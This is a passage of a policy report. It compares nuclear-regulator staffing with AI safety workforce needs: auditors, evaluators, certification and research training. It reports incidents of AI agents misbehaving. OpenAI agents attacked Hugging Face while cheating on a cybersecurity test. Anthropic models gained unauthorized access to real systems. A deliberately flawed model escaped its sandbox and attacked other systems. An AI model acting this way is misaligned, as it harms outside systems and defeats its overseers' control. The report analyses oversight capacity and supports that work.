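Suppose an agency employs 100 engineers and loses ten a year. Raising everyone's pay by $20,000 costs $2 million. If departures fall to six, the agency has paid $500,000 for each departure it prevented. Giving the $20,000 raise only to the 20 engineers most likely to leave costs $400,000. If that also prevents four departures, the agency has paid $100,000 for each.

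A retention bonus looks much cheaper than a higher pay scale, but it depends on managers knowing who would otherwise leave. Many of the controllers who took the FAA's retention bonus would probably have stayed without it. If staff need a job offer from a company to get a bonus, more of them will look for offers. A higher pay scale avoids these problems and may also attract better applicants. It makes most sense where a whole profession is hard to recruit, while bonuses suit a few posts where losing someone would do unusual harm.

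The NRC awarded only four retention bonuses in 2006, worth less than $35,000 in total. It spent more on preserving knowledge when people left. In what it called early replacement hiring, the NRC paid a successor to work alongside the current employee for up to a year before that employee left. It spent about $565,000 on 12 such posts in fiscal 2006, or $47,000 each. The method works only if people say well in advance that they are leaving.

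The NRC also rehired 46 retirees at a cost of about $2.3 million, or $50,000 each. Federal rules normally reduce a rehired retiree's pay because of the pension. In the earlier example, deducting the full $60,000 pension would leave the engineer with $90,000 in pay for a $150,000 job. Congress let the NRC waive this rule for hard-to-fill posts and temporary emergencies. Rehiring retirees reallocates existing specialists and so avoids the training lag, but it only postpones the need for successors.

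Fixed terms are another way to bring in people who don't want a career in government. They suit work that a recruit can learn quickly. If training takes 18 months, a recruit works unsupervised for only six months of a two-year term, but for two and a half years of a four-year term. The Epidemic Intelligence Service can rely on two-year terms because its officers do useful work within weeks.

Flexible working conditions cost less than any of these. In 2006, most of the NRC managers GAO consulted rated flexible schedules and remote work as very or extremely valuable. The inspector general's later audit also counted flexible schedules among the NRC's notable retention measures. But staff can't rely on such benefits if a new government may withdraw them. In 2025 the NRC carried out a return-to-office policy that affected nearly every employee, though nobody has shown how many people left because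 of it.

### New hiring powers and a hiring freeze

Agencies that hire slowly can lose candidates even when the pay is acceptable. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* found that NRC hiring involved eight steps and took 148 days on average. That average may be unreliable, since the inspector general also told the NRC to improve the dates in its staffing records.

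Managers had wanted the power to hire directly, without the usual competitive procedure, since at least 2006, when the government's personnel office refused to grant it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors, gave the NRC additional hiring and pay powers. NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, its 2025 reply to questions from senators, reports 27 direct hires since October 2024. It gives no figures for extra pay under the act, though the senators also asked about that.

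The new powers had little chance to work. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring, and exceptions at the NRC needed approval from its top management. In March David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, described plans to let departures gradually reduce the workforce (Camacho, 2025, *Nuclear regulators signal shift to vigorous licensing*). By November the administration was saying that the NRC would have to grow (Washington Examiner, 2025, *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*). The fiscal 2027 budget request then proposed 7% fewer staff and no money for a university nuclear education program that had received $12.4 million the year before.

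The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost 510 permanent employees and gained 59 in the 16 months to April 2026, according to its *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). About 67% of those who left retired, and most of the rest resigned. The 510 include 112 people who accepted the administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. The NRC had let every employee apply for the offer, however critical their job. Six of the 112 were senior resident inspectors at power plants in a single region.

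A wave of senior leaders also retired or left for industry. The NRC's head of human resources, Jennifer Golder, said their departure had created a "knowledge vacuum". Supervisors received toolkits to help them quickly collect information from departing staff. These were a poor substitute for the months that successors once spent alongside their predecessors.

These figures don't show that people left because of pay. The NRC didn't report how many retirees took jobs in industry, and its staff had also faced political pressure, the return to the office and a reorganization due to take effect in June 2026. Higher pay might have kept some staff, but it could hardly have made up for the uncertainty about their jobs. In the earlier example, if the agency's yearly risk of layoffs rose from 2% to 20%, the average loss would rise from $1,500 to $15,000, and the agency would lose its advantage in job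 security.

The NRC now has to recruit even to fill the positions in its reduced budget. Starting from 2,885 employees in January 2025, these departures and hires would leave about 2,430, roughly 300 below the number its 2026 budget allows, excluding the inspector general's office, and 110 below the request for 2027. The estimate excludes changes in temporary staff. The personnel office lifted the hiring freeze for the NRC in January 2026, and by late April another 56 permanent recruits were due to start, including the largest class yet in its entry-level apprenticeship program.

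Commissioners disagree about whether a smaller staff can handle the work. At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Douglas Weaver argued that the NRC was changing its application reviews to focus more on what matters most for safety. He said it was looking for about 80 more people. It had recently approved an advanced reactor months ahead of schedule and renewed another reactor's license in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever.

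Bradley Crowell was less confident. He told the senators that the NRC had met such deadlines because it was handling roughly one application at a time, and that it might struggle when several companies applied at once with different designs. His concern is plausible because only a few people may have the expertise needed for each design. Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, added that pressure to work faster increases the risk of error. Early approvals can't show whether the safety reviews were sound, because the faults of a weak review may not become apparent for years.

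### Industry experience and independence

Recruits from industry know how reactors work in practice and where companies are likely to make mistakes. They may also favor former colleagues or hope to return to a better-paid job. An agency can reduce these risks by barring recruits from decisions about their recent employers and by limiting the work they may do for regulated companies after they leave. But these limits make the agency less attractive to the people it most needs. If only three engineers understand a new reactor and all three helped to design it, a strict rule would leave nobody qualified to review it.

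A *secondment*, or detail, is a temporary loan of an employee from another organization. It can avoid the pay gap if the lender keeps paying the normal salary, but it may leave the employee's loyalties unclear. A dispute of this kind arose at the same hearing over the three-member steering committee overseeing the NRC's rewriting of its rules, which included one person on detail from outside. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked whom the committee reported to, because he feared that the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, was influencing the regulator. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the committee managed the project and did not write the rules, and that commissioners still made their own decisions. He also confirmed that no representative of the commissioners attended its meetings. The exchange shows how a loan can damage trust when outsiders can't see who directs the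 borrowed employee, though it isn't evidence of improper influence.

Government AI institutes face the same choices, probably with a wider pay gap. They recruit from the same small group of specialists as METR, which pays very high salaries, so a $7,000 incentive would make little difference. Even so, the British government's AI Security Institute was the largest technical employer in the 2025 headcount. The purpose of the work and the chance to influence policy can evidently attract some people who could earn more elsewhere. The headcount doesn't show how long they stay, which matters more once an institute depends on what they have learned.

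## Which AI safety jobs resemble these workforces?

Nuclear regulators can train newcomers partly because they review reactors against written requirements. Some AI safety jobs are close to this kind of work. The field has five kinds of operational work: security, model evaluation, monitoring and incident response, auditing, and regulatory inspection. The table gives a rough judgment of how easily an employer could teach and check each one.

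| Work | Can employers specify the tasks? | Can they test competence? | Can they supervise novices? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Mostly | Yes, with staged attacks | Yes | Cybersecurity |
| Model evaluation | Running tests, yes; interpreting results, only partly | Partly, using models with known faults | Yes, when running tests | Oak Ridge operators, who ran machines that physicists had designed |
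| Monitoring and incident response | Reviewing alerts, mostly; investigating new kinds of incident, only partly | Yes for alerts, by mixing in known cases | Yes, if experienced staff recheck a sample | FBI linguists; the Epidemic Intelligence Service |
| Auditing | Yes, where a company's commitments are precise | Partly, by having a second team repeat the work | Yes, on records and documents | Nuclear license reviews |
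| Regulatory inspection | Only once detailed rules exist | Only once detailed rules exist | Yes, alongside experienced inspectors | Reactor and drug factory inspection |

### What the jobs involve

Security staff protect an AI company's models from theft and, increasingly, stop the models from reaching outside systems. Most of these tasks are common in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. A tester can check either measure by trying to get around it.

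Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic has a written procedure that it asks outside organizations to follow when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should run the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and check beforehand that the sandbox is sealed. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and watch it in real time. A novice could learn these steps quickly.

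Interpreting the results is harder. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its makers, for relying on anecdotes and having no control conditions. An employer could still test part of an evaluator's skill. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The employer could ask trainees to find the fault in a model like this. But the exercise would cover only faults that somebody already knows how to produce.

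Monitoring staff review alerts from automated systems and, like the FBI's linguists, can have more material than they can handle. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Rechecking a sample of each reviewer's decisions would catch some of these errors, if experienced staff had time.

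Incident investigators need more judgment, because they often don't know in advance what went wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A few trainees might have helped by checking the agents' findings against the records, much as new epidemic officers checked polio cases.

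Auditors check whether a company has done what the law or its own policy requires. If a policy requires a particular test before every release, a junior auditor can look for the result, but if it requires "adequate" safeguards, the auditor needs to know enough about AI safety to judge what is adequate.

Inspectors do similar work with government powers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block dangerous models. He compares this to the FAA's technical inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But AI inspectors would have far fewer detailed standards to apply than aircraft inspectors do.

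### Why demand rose in 2026

Companies were already hiring before the worst incidents became public. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse of its models, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026).

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after someone misconfigured an outside evaluator's sandbox. The AI Security Institute reported another case involving an Anthropic model in August. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a loss of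 control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In September Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

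OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. One critic said that none of the four groups could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Adding evaluators achieves little if restrictions like these keep them from seeing the evidence.

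Embedded evaluation probably takes more staff time than testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

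These commitments are voluntary, and it is unclear who will pay for them in the long run. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work but is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A company could also end an arrangement after evaluators have hired people for it, much as federal agencies withdrew job offers from CyberCorps students.

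Legal requirements should create steadier demand. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

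The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the one a chamber sends to the other), requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The bill also creates work for state officials, who must review the reports that companies file within 72 hours of serious incidents.

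California's AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The register doesn't require any company to commission an audit, so it will regulate this market more than enlarge it. It may open a year after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

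### Anthropic's temporary transfer of engineers

Companies can meet some of the demand by reassigning their own staff, as the Manhattan Project's contractors did. In early April 2026, before the July disclosures, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

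The transfer was large for AI safety. A few weeks earlier, Glass.ai had found only 119 full-time safety staff at Anthropic, although it counted different kinds of work. Anthropic required each team to meet exit criteria before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer, after about three months, which is less time than a new air traffic controller spends at the academy.

Anthropic says that, besides blocking outbound traffic and cutting standing access, it retired old infrastructure, made internal services verify one another's identity, and got better at detecting unexpected behavior on its machines. But it didn't publish the exit criteria or say how many weaknesses it had found before and after, how many of the 150 worked on security, or how much help they needed from specialists. So the account shows that a company can move people quickly, but gives outsiders little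 evidence of how well they did the work.

The transfer enlarged the security workforce only briefly, since most teams were free to return to their old jobs. But temporary staff are more useful for fixing a system than for watching it every day, because their improvements may last after they leave. A default block on outbound traffic stays in place after the engineer who set it up has left, though someone has to maintain it. Contact tracing, by contrast, had to start again with every new case, so its benefits largely stopped when the tracers left.

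Anthropic acknowledges that the effort also missed evaluations, especially those that other organizations ran. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterward. The three incidents it disclosed in July show that 150 extra people can't fix a risk that nobody has assigned to them. Those incidents happened in an outside evaluator's environment, so they don't show that the engineers did poor work on Anthropic's own systems.

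### How many auditors would annual audits need?

A company can't use its own engineers for an independent audit, so it needs outside evaluators. Published figures on them mostly describe single projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months (24 person-months). They will examine only whether models try to subvert their own controls and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

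California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the estimate covers software, administration and handling complaints. It doesn't include the audits, and the agency gave no headcount.

Some critics think the current teams are far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that reading its internal documents alone would take most of their time. He doesn't say how many people would be enough.

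A simple calculation shows which numbers matter most. Everything in this list is an assumption:

- *Firms:* ten companies need an audit every year. Six signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation in 2026, and others may meet Illinois's thresholds by 2028.
- *Auditor-months per audit:* 24, the same as Apollo's pilot. An audit of whether a company follows its policies could take much less time, or more if it covers every risk.
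- *Working time:* each auditor spends ten months a year on audits.
- *Starting staff:* ten qualified people take auditing jobs in January 2027.
- *Training lag:* 12 months.
- *Attrition:* 20% a year, among trainees as well as qualified auditors.

Ten audits take 240 auditor-months, so employers need 240 / 10 = 24 auditors. Of the ten who start in January 2027, eight remain a year later, so employers need 16 more. Because a fifth of trainees leave, employers must recruit 16 / 0.8 = 20 trainees in January 2027, or two for each experienced auditor. After that, about five auditors leave each year, and replacing them takes six recruits. A course sized to train 20 people in the first year would then produce far more graduates than employers need, like the surplus of physicists but on a smaller scale.

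If training takes two years, people who start in January 2027 won't be ready until 2029. The eight remaining auditors could supply at most 80 auditor-months in 2028. That is eight auditor-months per audit, a third of the assumed requirement.

The total depends mostly on the number of firms and the depth of each audit.

| Kind of audit (all figures assumed) | Firms | Auditor-months per audit | Auditors needed |
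|---|---|---|---|
| Short check of documents | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Project like Apollo's | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Permanent team of six at each company | 15 | 60 | 90 |

The number of auditors needed also depends on when the audits happen. If all ten companies wanted their audits in the same four months, with six auditors each, they would need 60 people instead of 24. AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If auditors faced the same rule, a scarce specialist couldn't work on two companies' audits in the same week.

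Twenty-four people would be 4% of the technical safety staff counted in 2025, but about two-thirds as many as METR employed in the summer of 2026. Not all of them need to be AI safety specialists. If specialists did a quarter of the work, six would be enough, and accountants or cybersecurity auditors could do the rest. The engrossed Illinois bill allows this division of work because an audit firm can contract with experts instead of employing them.

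Independence rules could make it harder to find specialists to evaluate AI companies. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Consultancies can supply staff quickly, but the largest ones are likely to have AI companies as partners or clients. Accenture, for example, runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

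### Should auditors need a certificate now?

Certification could help companies find competent auditors and make it harder for them to pick lenient ones. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said in 2024 that the need for expertise, independence and confidentiality might justify certifying auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes this advice. It also quotes the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which said a register would help companies that had never bought such an audit.

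Industry groups opposed California's bill as premature. In a letter to legislators, the software association BSA (2025) called AI auditing immature and warned that the bill, combined with another, would cut short the development of global standards. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but the AI Security Institute's criticism of scheming tests supports the claim that auditing is immature. The state's Board of Accountancy was concerned that the bill would lead to inconsistencies in who could conduct audits and how.

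The main risk is that a certificate would keep a poor method in use. Suppose an examination in 2025 had tested how well auditors evaluate finished models shortly before release. If Apollo is right, that method could not have caught the Hugging Face incident a year later. Certified auditors would still have had a reason to keep selling it, and companies could have cited the certificate as proof of good practice.

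This argument is weaker for work that changes slowly. A regulator could already test whether auditors know how to protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest, keep evidence and check that a sandbox is sealed. For methods that experts still dispute, the regulator could require auditors to publish their reasoning instead.

California's law is close to that compromise. Auditors must list the standards they use and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy. They must follow widely recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must also state what they couldn't assess and assign a team with the necessary skills. Licensed accountants can meet some of these requirements by following their own profession's rules, although a good accountant may know little about testing a model.

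The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, so some customers will probably take the number as a sign of quality. Before certifying anyone in a particular method, a regulator could give several audit teams the same company records, containing a few known violations. If the teams often missed the violations or disagreed about them, customers would learn very little from a certificate in that method.

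## Why might the lessons fail for AI safety research?

A regulator can test whether an auditor knows how to seal a sandbox. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a researcher can tell if a future model, more capable than its makers, would still behave well when they could no longer check its work. The argument that the older lessons fail for AI safety research starts from that difference:

1. Mass training works when employers can specify the tasks, test who is competent and recognize success.
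2. For much AI safety research, employers can't yet do these things.
3. So the number of researchers is a poor measure of progress in that research, and training many more may add little.

The precedents mostly support the first premise. Los Alamos is a partial exception, because a test explosion could show whether its research had worked. So a field may be able to expand without settled methods if it has a clear test of success.

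*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the AI Security Institute, provides the best support for the second premise. It defines a task as *crisp* if experts can verify the result, as with the code for an experiment, and *fuzzy* if reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as with the implications of a research paper. People judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture shows a bus, but their judgment on others is systematically wrong.

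The researchers think these harder tasks are common in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make models pursue the aims people intend. A company that wants a more capable model can change the training and check whether the model's score improves on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). But the company can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does serious harm. Alignment researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply about the model they care about.

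The conclusion doesn't follow for the whole field, because safety researchers also do many well-defined tasks. Extra staff can speed up a project if those tasks take up most of its time, but not if most of the delay comes from a few difficult judgments.

### Is AI safety preparadigmatic?

The word "preparadigmatic" comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he argued that in normal periods scientists work within a paradigm, which supplies puzzles to solve. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools disagree about which puzzles matter and what would count as solving them. Students then have no standard set of problems to work through to learn the field.

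Alignment research lacks standard kinds of result, so readers often need to know an author's whole approach before they can judge a result. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, most papers prove one of a few familiar kinds of result, and a trained reader can tell what a paper contributes without knowing who wrote it.

Many alignment researchers accept the label "pre-paradigmatic". John Wentworth, for example, has argued that experts in the field share a fundamental confusion about its subject. The glossary entry *Pre-paradigmatic* applies the term to alignment in general and to agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. It defines such a field as one that lacks agreed concepts, theories and methods, but adds that researchers broadly agree on the problems they want to explain. If so, they disagree more about methods than about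 aims.

Other researchers think the label is overused. One critic objected that Kuhn's account rests on historical case studies, and said he knew of no study since the 1960s that had tested it on data. He also thought AI safety resembled complex engineering, such as the Apollo program, because it aims to produce a particular working system. That comparison would favor expanding the field, since Apollo employed hundreds of thousands of people. But Apollo's engineers could test a rocket before putting anyone on it, and they knew what a successful landing looked like.

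The critic considered Kuhn's ideas more useful for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, because researchers can test their predictions on existing models. "Preparadigmatic" therefore describes AI safety's theories about future systems well, but its experiments on present ones much less well.

### Few people can judge or teach research

Where research methods are unsettled, employers rely on people who have watched a candidate work. The hiring managers MATS interviewed cared most about references from trusted researchers, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They also wanted "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and decide when to abandon them. Some said a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision.

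MATS's selection data also suggest that ability is hard to test. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 program. An unsigned MATS analysis of an earlier cohort, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, found that a coding test modestly predicted which applicants mentors would choose but did not predict how mentors later rated them. Coding ability could still matter, because if everyone admitted codes well, differences in coding will explain little of their later performance, even if a weak coder would have failed.

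MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that references from AI safety organizations best predicted whom mentors ranked. Relying on such references can exclude able outsiders, as can personal recruiting like the Manhattan Project's.

Research training also uses many mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for each cohort of 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, training 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year in three cohorts would require 560 to 690 mentors at a time, about as many people as the whole technical AI safety workforce in 2025 (about 600). Mentors work part-time, and other programs may give each mentor more fellows, so training that many people may still be possible. But the ratio shows why new graduates have trouble finding supervision in their first jobs.

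Research managers could relieve part of this shortage. They keep projects on schedule and help junior staff with everyday problems, which leaves senior researchers more time for scientific questions. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, since the work takes management experience and some knowledge of the research. But according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Organizations could therefore recruit experienced managers from other sciences and teach them about AI safety, though they would still need senior researchers to decide what is worth studying.

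### Does more research mean more progress?

Researchers in a larger field may also have more trouble noticing good ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and suggests two reasons why growth might slow progress. Overloaded readers may judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, which discourages unfamiliar ideas. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

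The measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. The table shows how the results vary with the number of papers a field publishes each year.

| Papers a year | Share of papers that are disruptive | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 16.7%, while the share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

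Silva counted nearly 1,300 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, which puts AI safety near the top row of the table. If the count kept growing as fast as it did from 2020 to 2025, it would pass 10,000 in about three years. Safety papers also compete for readers with other AI research, and the same ten conferences published about 20,000 papers in 2025. The problem could therefore affect safety researchers before their own field is large.

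This is only indirect evidence about the value of more researchers. A paper can be useful without being disruptive or widely cited. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out other causes. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about their study, calls it plausible but makes an exception for advances that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. A safety technique that any laboratory could confirm might spread just as quickly.

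No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of how unevenly safety researchers contribute. Even if a few people produce most of the progress, mass training is wasteful only if anyone can identify those people in advance. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants would become leading researchers. If selectors can get eight of them into a class of 100, training the other 900 applicants adds only two. If selectors do no better than chance, the class contains one on average, and training everyone else adds nine. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes even the best selection methods as only moderately related to job performance, which weakens the case for keeping classes small.

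### Could newcomers supply the missing ideas?

People who want to expand the field can argue that its lack of settled methods is a reason to recruit outsiders. Kuhn thought that the inventors of new paradigms were usually young or new to their field. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organizations, including Apollo Research. Most alumni of such programs also seem not to have done an earlier AI safety fellowship, since only 12% of those in one dataset listed one.

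Newcomers don't necessarily have new ideas. Chu and Evans found that scientists' reliance on famous papers depended much more on the field's size when they wrote than on its size when they joined. Fellows who need a reference from an established mentor also have a reason to work on the mentor's existing questions. To get new approaches, a program would have to give some fellows time and money to pursue ideas their mentors doubt, and accept that most of those ideas will fail.

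A training program can also help create the field it teaches, as the Epidemic Intelligence Service did with field epidemiology. This suggests that a field doesn't have to settle its methods before it trains anyone. But the Service's officers could count cases and often find out within weeks whether they had identified the source. Safety researchers can get similar feedback from experiments on current models, which is another reason to expect training to work better for that research than for research on future systems.

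### Safety skills that make AI more capable

Training more AI safety researchers could speed up AI development, whereas training more air traffic controllers doesn't create more air traffic. Safety researchers learn to train, test and debug models, which companies also need for ordinary products. Some safety research can also speed up development, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is usually worth more to customers.

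Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* roughly estimates how many people leave for such work. Clay collected LinkedIn profiles for 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. About 80% still seemed to work in AI safety, and about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of those 30 may do security or policy work, and some might have joined an AI company without a fellowship. But the estimate leaves out people on safety teams whose work also improves products.

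If the estimate is right, most fellows aren't leaving to make AI more capable. Whether the loss matters depends on what the 30 people do. One engineer who makes training much more efficient could have a larger effect than many who do routine work.

### Who would employ the graduates?

The 80% figure is also the main evidence that fellowships lead to careers in AI safety, but it is weak. Clay used AI tools and quick personal judgments to classify people's jobs, and calls the result "directional". The data omit alumni who didn't list their fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS reports the same percentage for its own alumni, but neither figure shows how many would have entered the field anyway.

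An unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey has similar problems. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and the results for employers are inconsistent. When asked how the program had helped, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. If those answers are typical, much of a fellowship's value lies in helping employers find and trust people who may already be capable, which helps the field less than creating new ability would.

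High retention will be hard to maintain as fellowships grow. If the 2025 workforce of 1,100 grew by 20% to 40% in a year, it would add 220 to 440 jobs. If 10% of the workforce left, replacing them might open another 110. That would make 330 to 550 openings for the 2,000 to 2,500 people due to finish fellowships in 2026, or roughly four to eight people per opening.

That ratio probably exaggerates the competition. Some graduates are still students or already have jobs, the headcount leaves out many academics, and some people complete two fellowships. But if 80% of the graduates stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than its entire workforce in 2025. Either the field is growing much faster than the counts show, or the retention rate will fall.

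The world may need far more safety research than anyone pays for, because the people it protects don't buy it. Most of the demand comes from philanthropic funders, governments and a few AI companies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, too few for the field's needs. Grantmakers may have money but no time to assess a new organization that could hire graduates. Some larger employers that MATS interviewed could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

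### Can AI agents do the research?

AI safety students risk losing funding, as physics students did in 1964, but they also face a new risk, that machines could do the research first. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents outperformed human researchers earlier in 2026 at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems.

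They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests in disguise. For each one, the agents tried to improve a small, publicly available model:

1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five others, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results.
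3. Another program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified it if its general ability had clearly fallen.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

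(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of its 60-point gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, while the ordinary average would be 50%.

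The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one of seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

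The comparison between researchers and agents was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents learned from about 150 attempts and only their best one counted. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one. People who could run experiments for two days might have done much better.

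Human guidance didn't help the agents, which did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own. But all the agents had read research by people, and they mostly refined methods from it. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used versions of one published technique. In Kuhn's terms, the agents were solving puzzles inside an existing paradigm, where people had already identified the failures and built the benchmarks.

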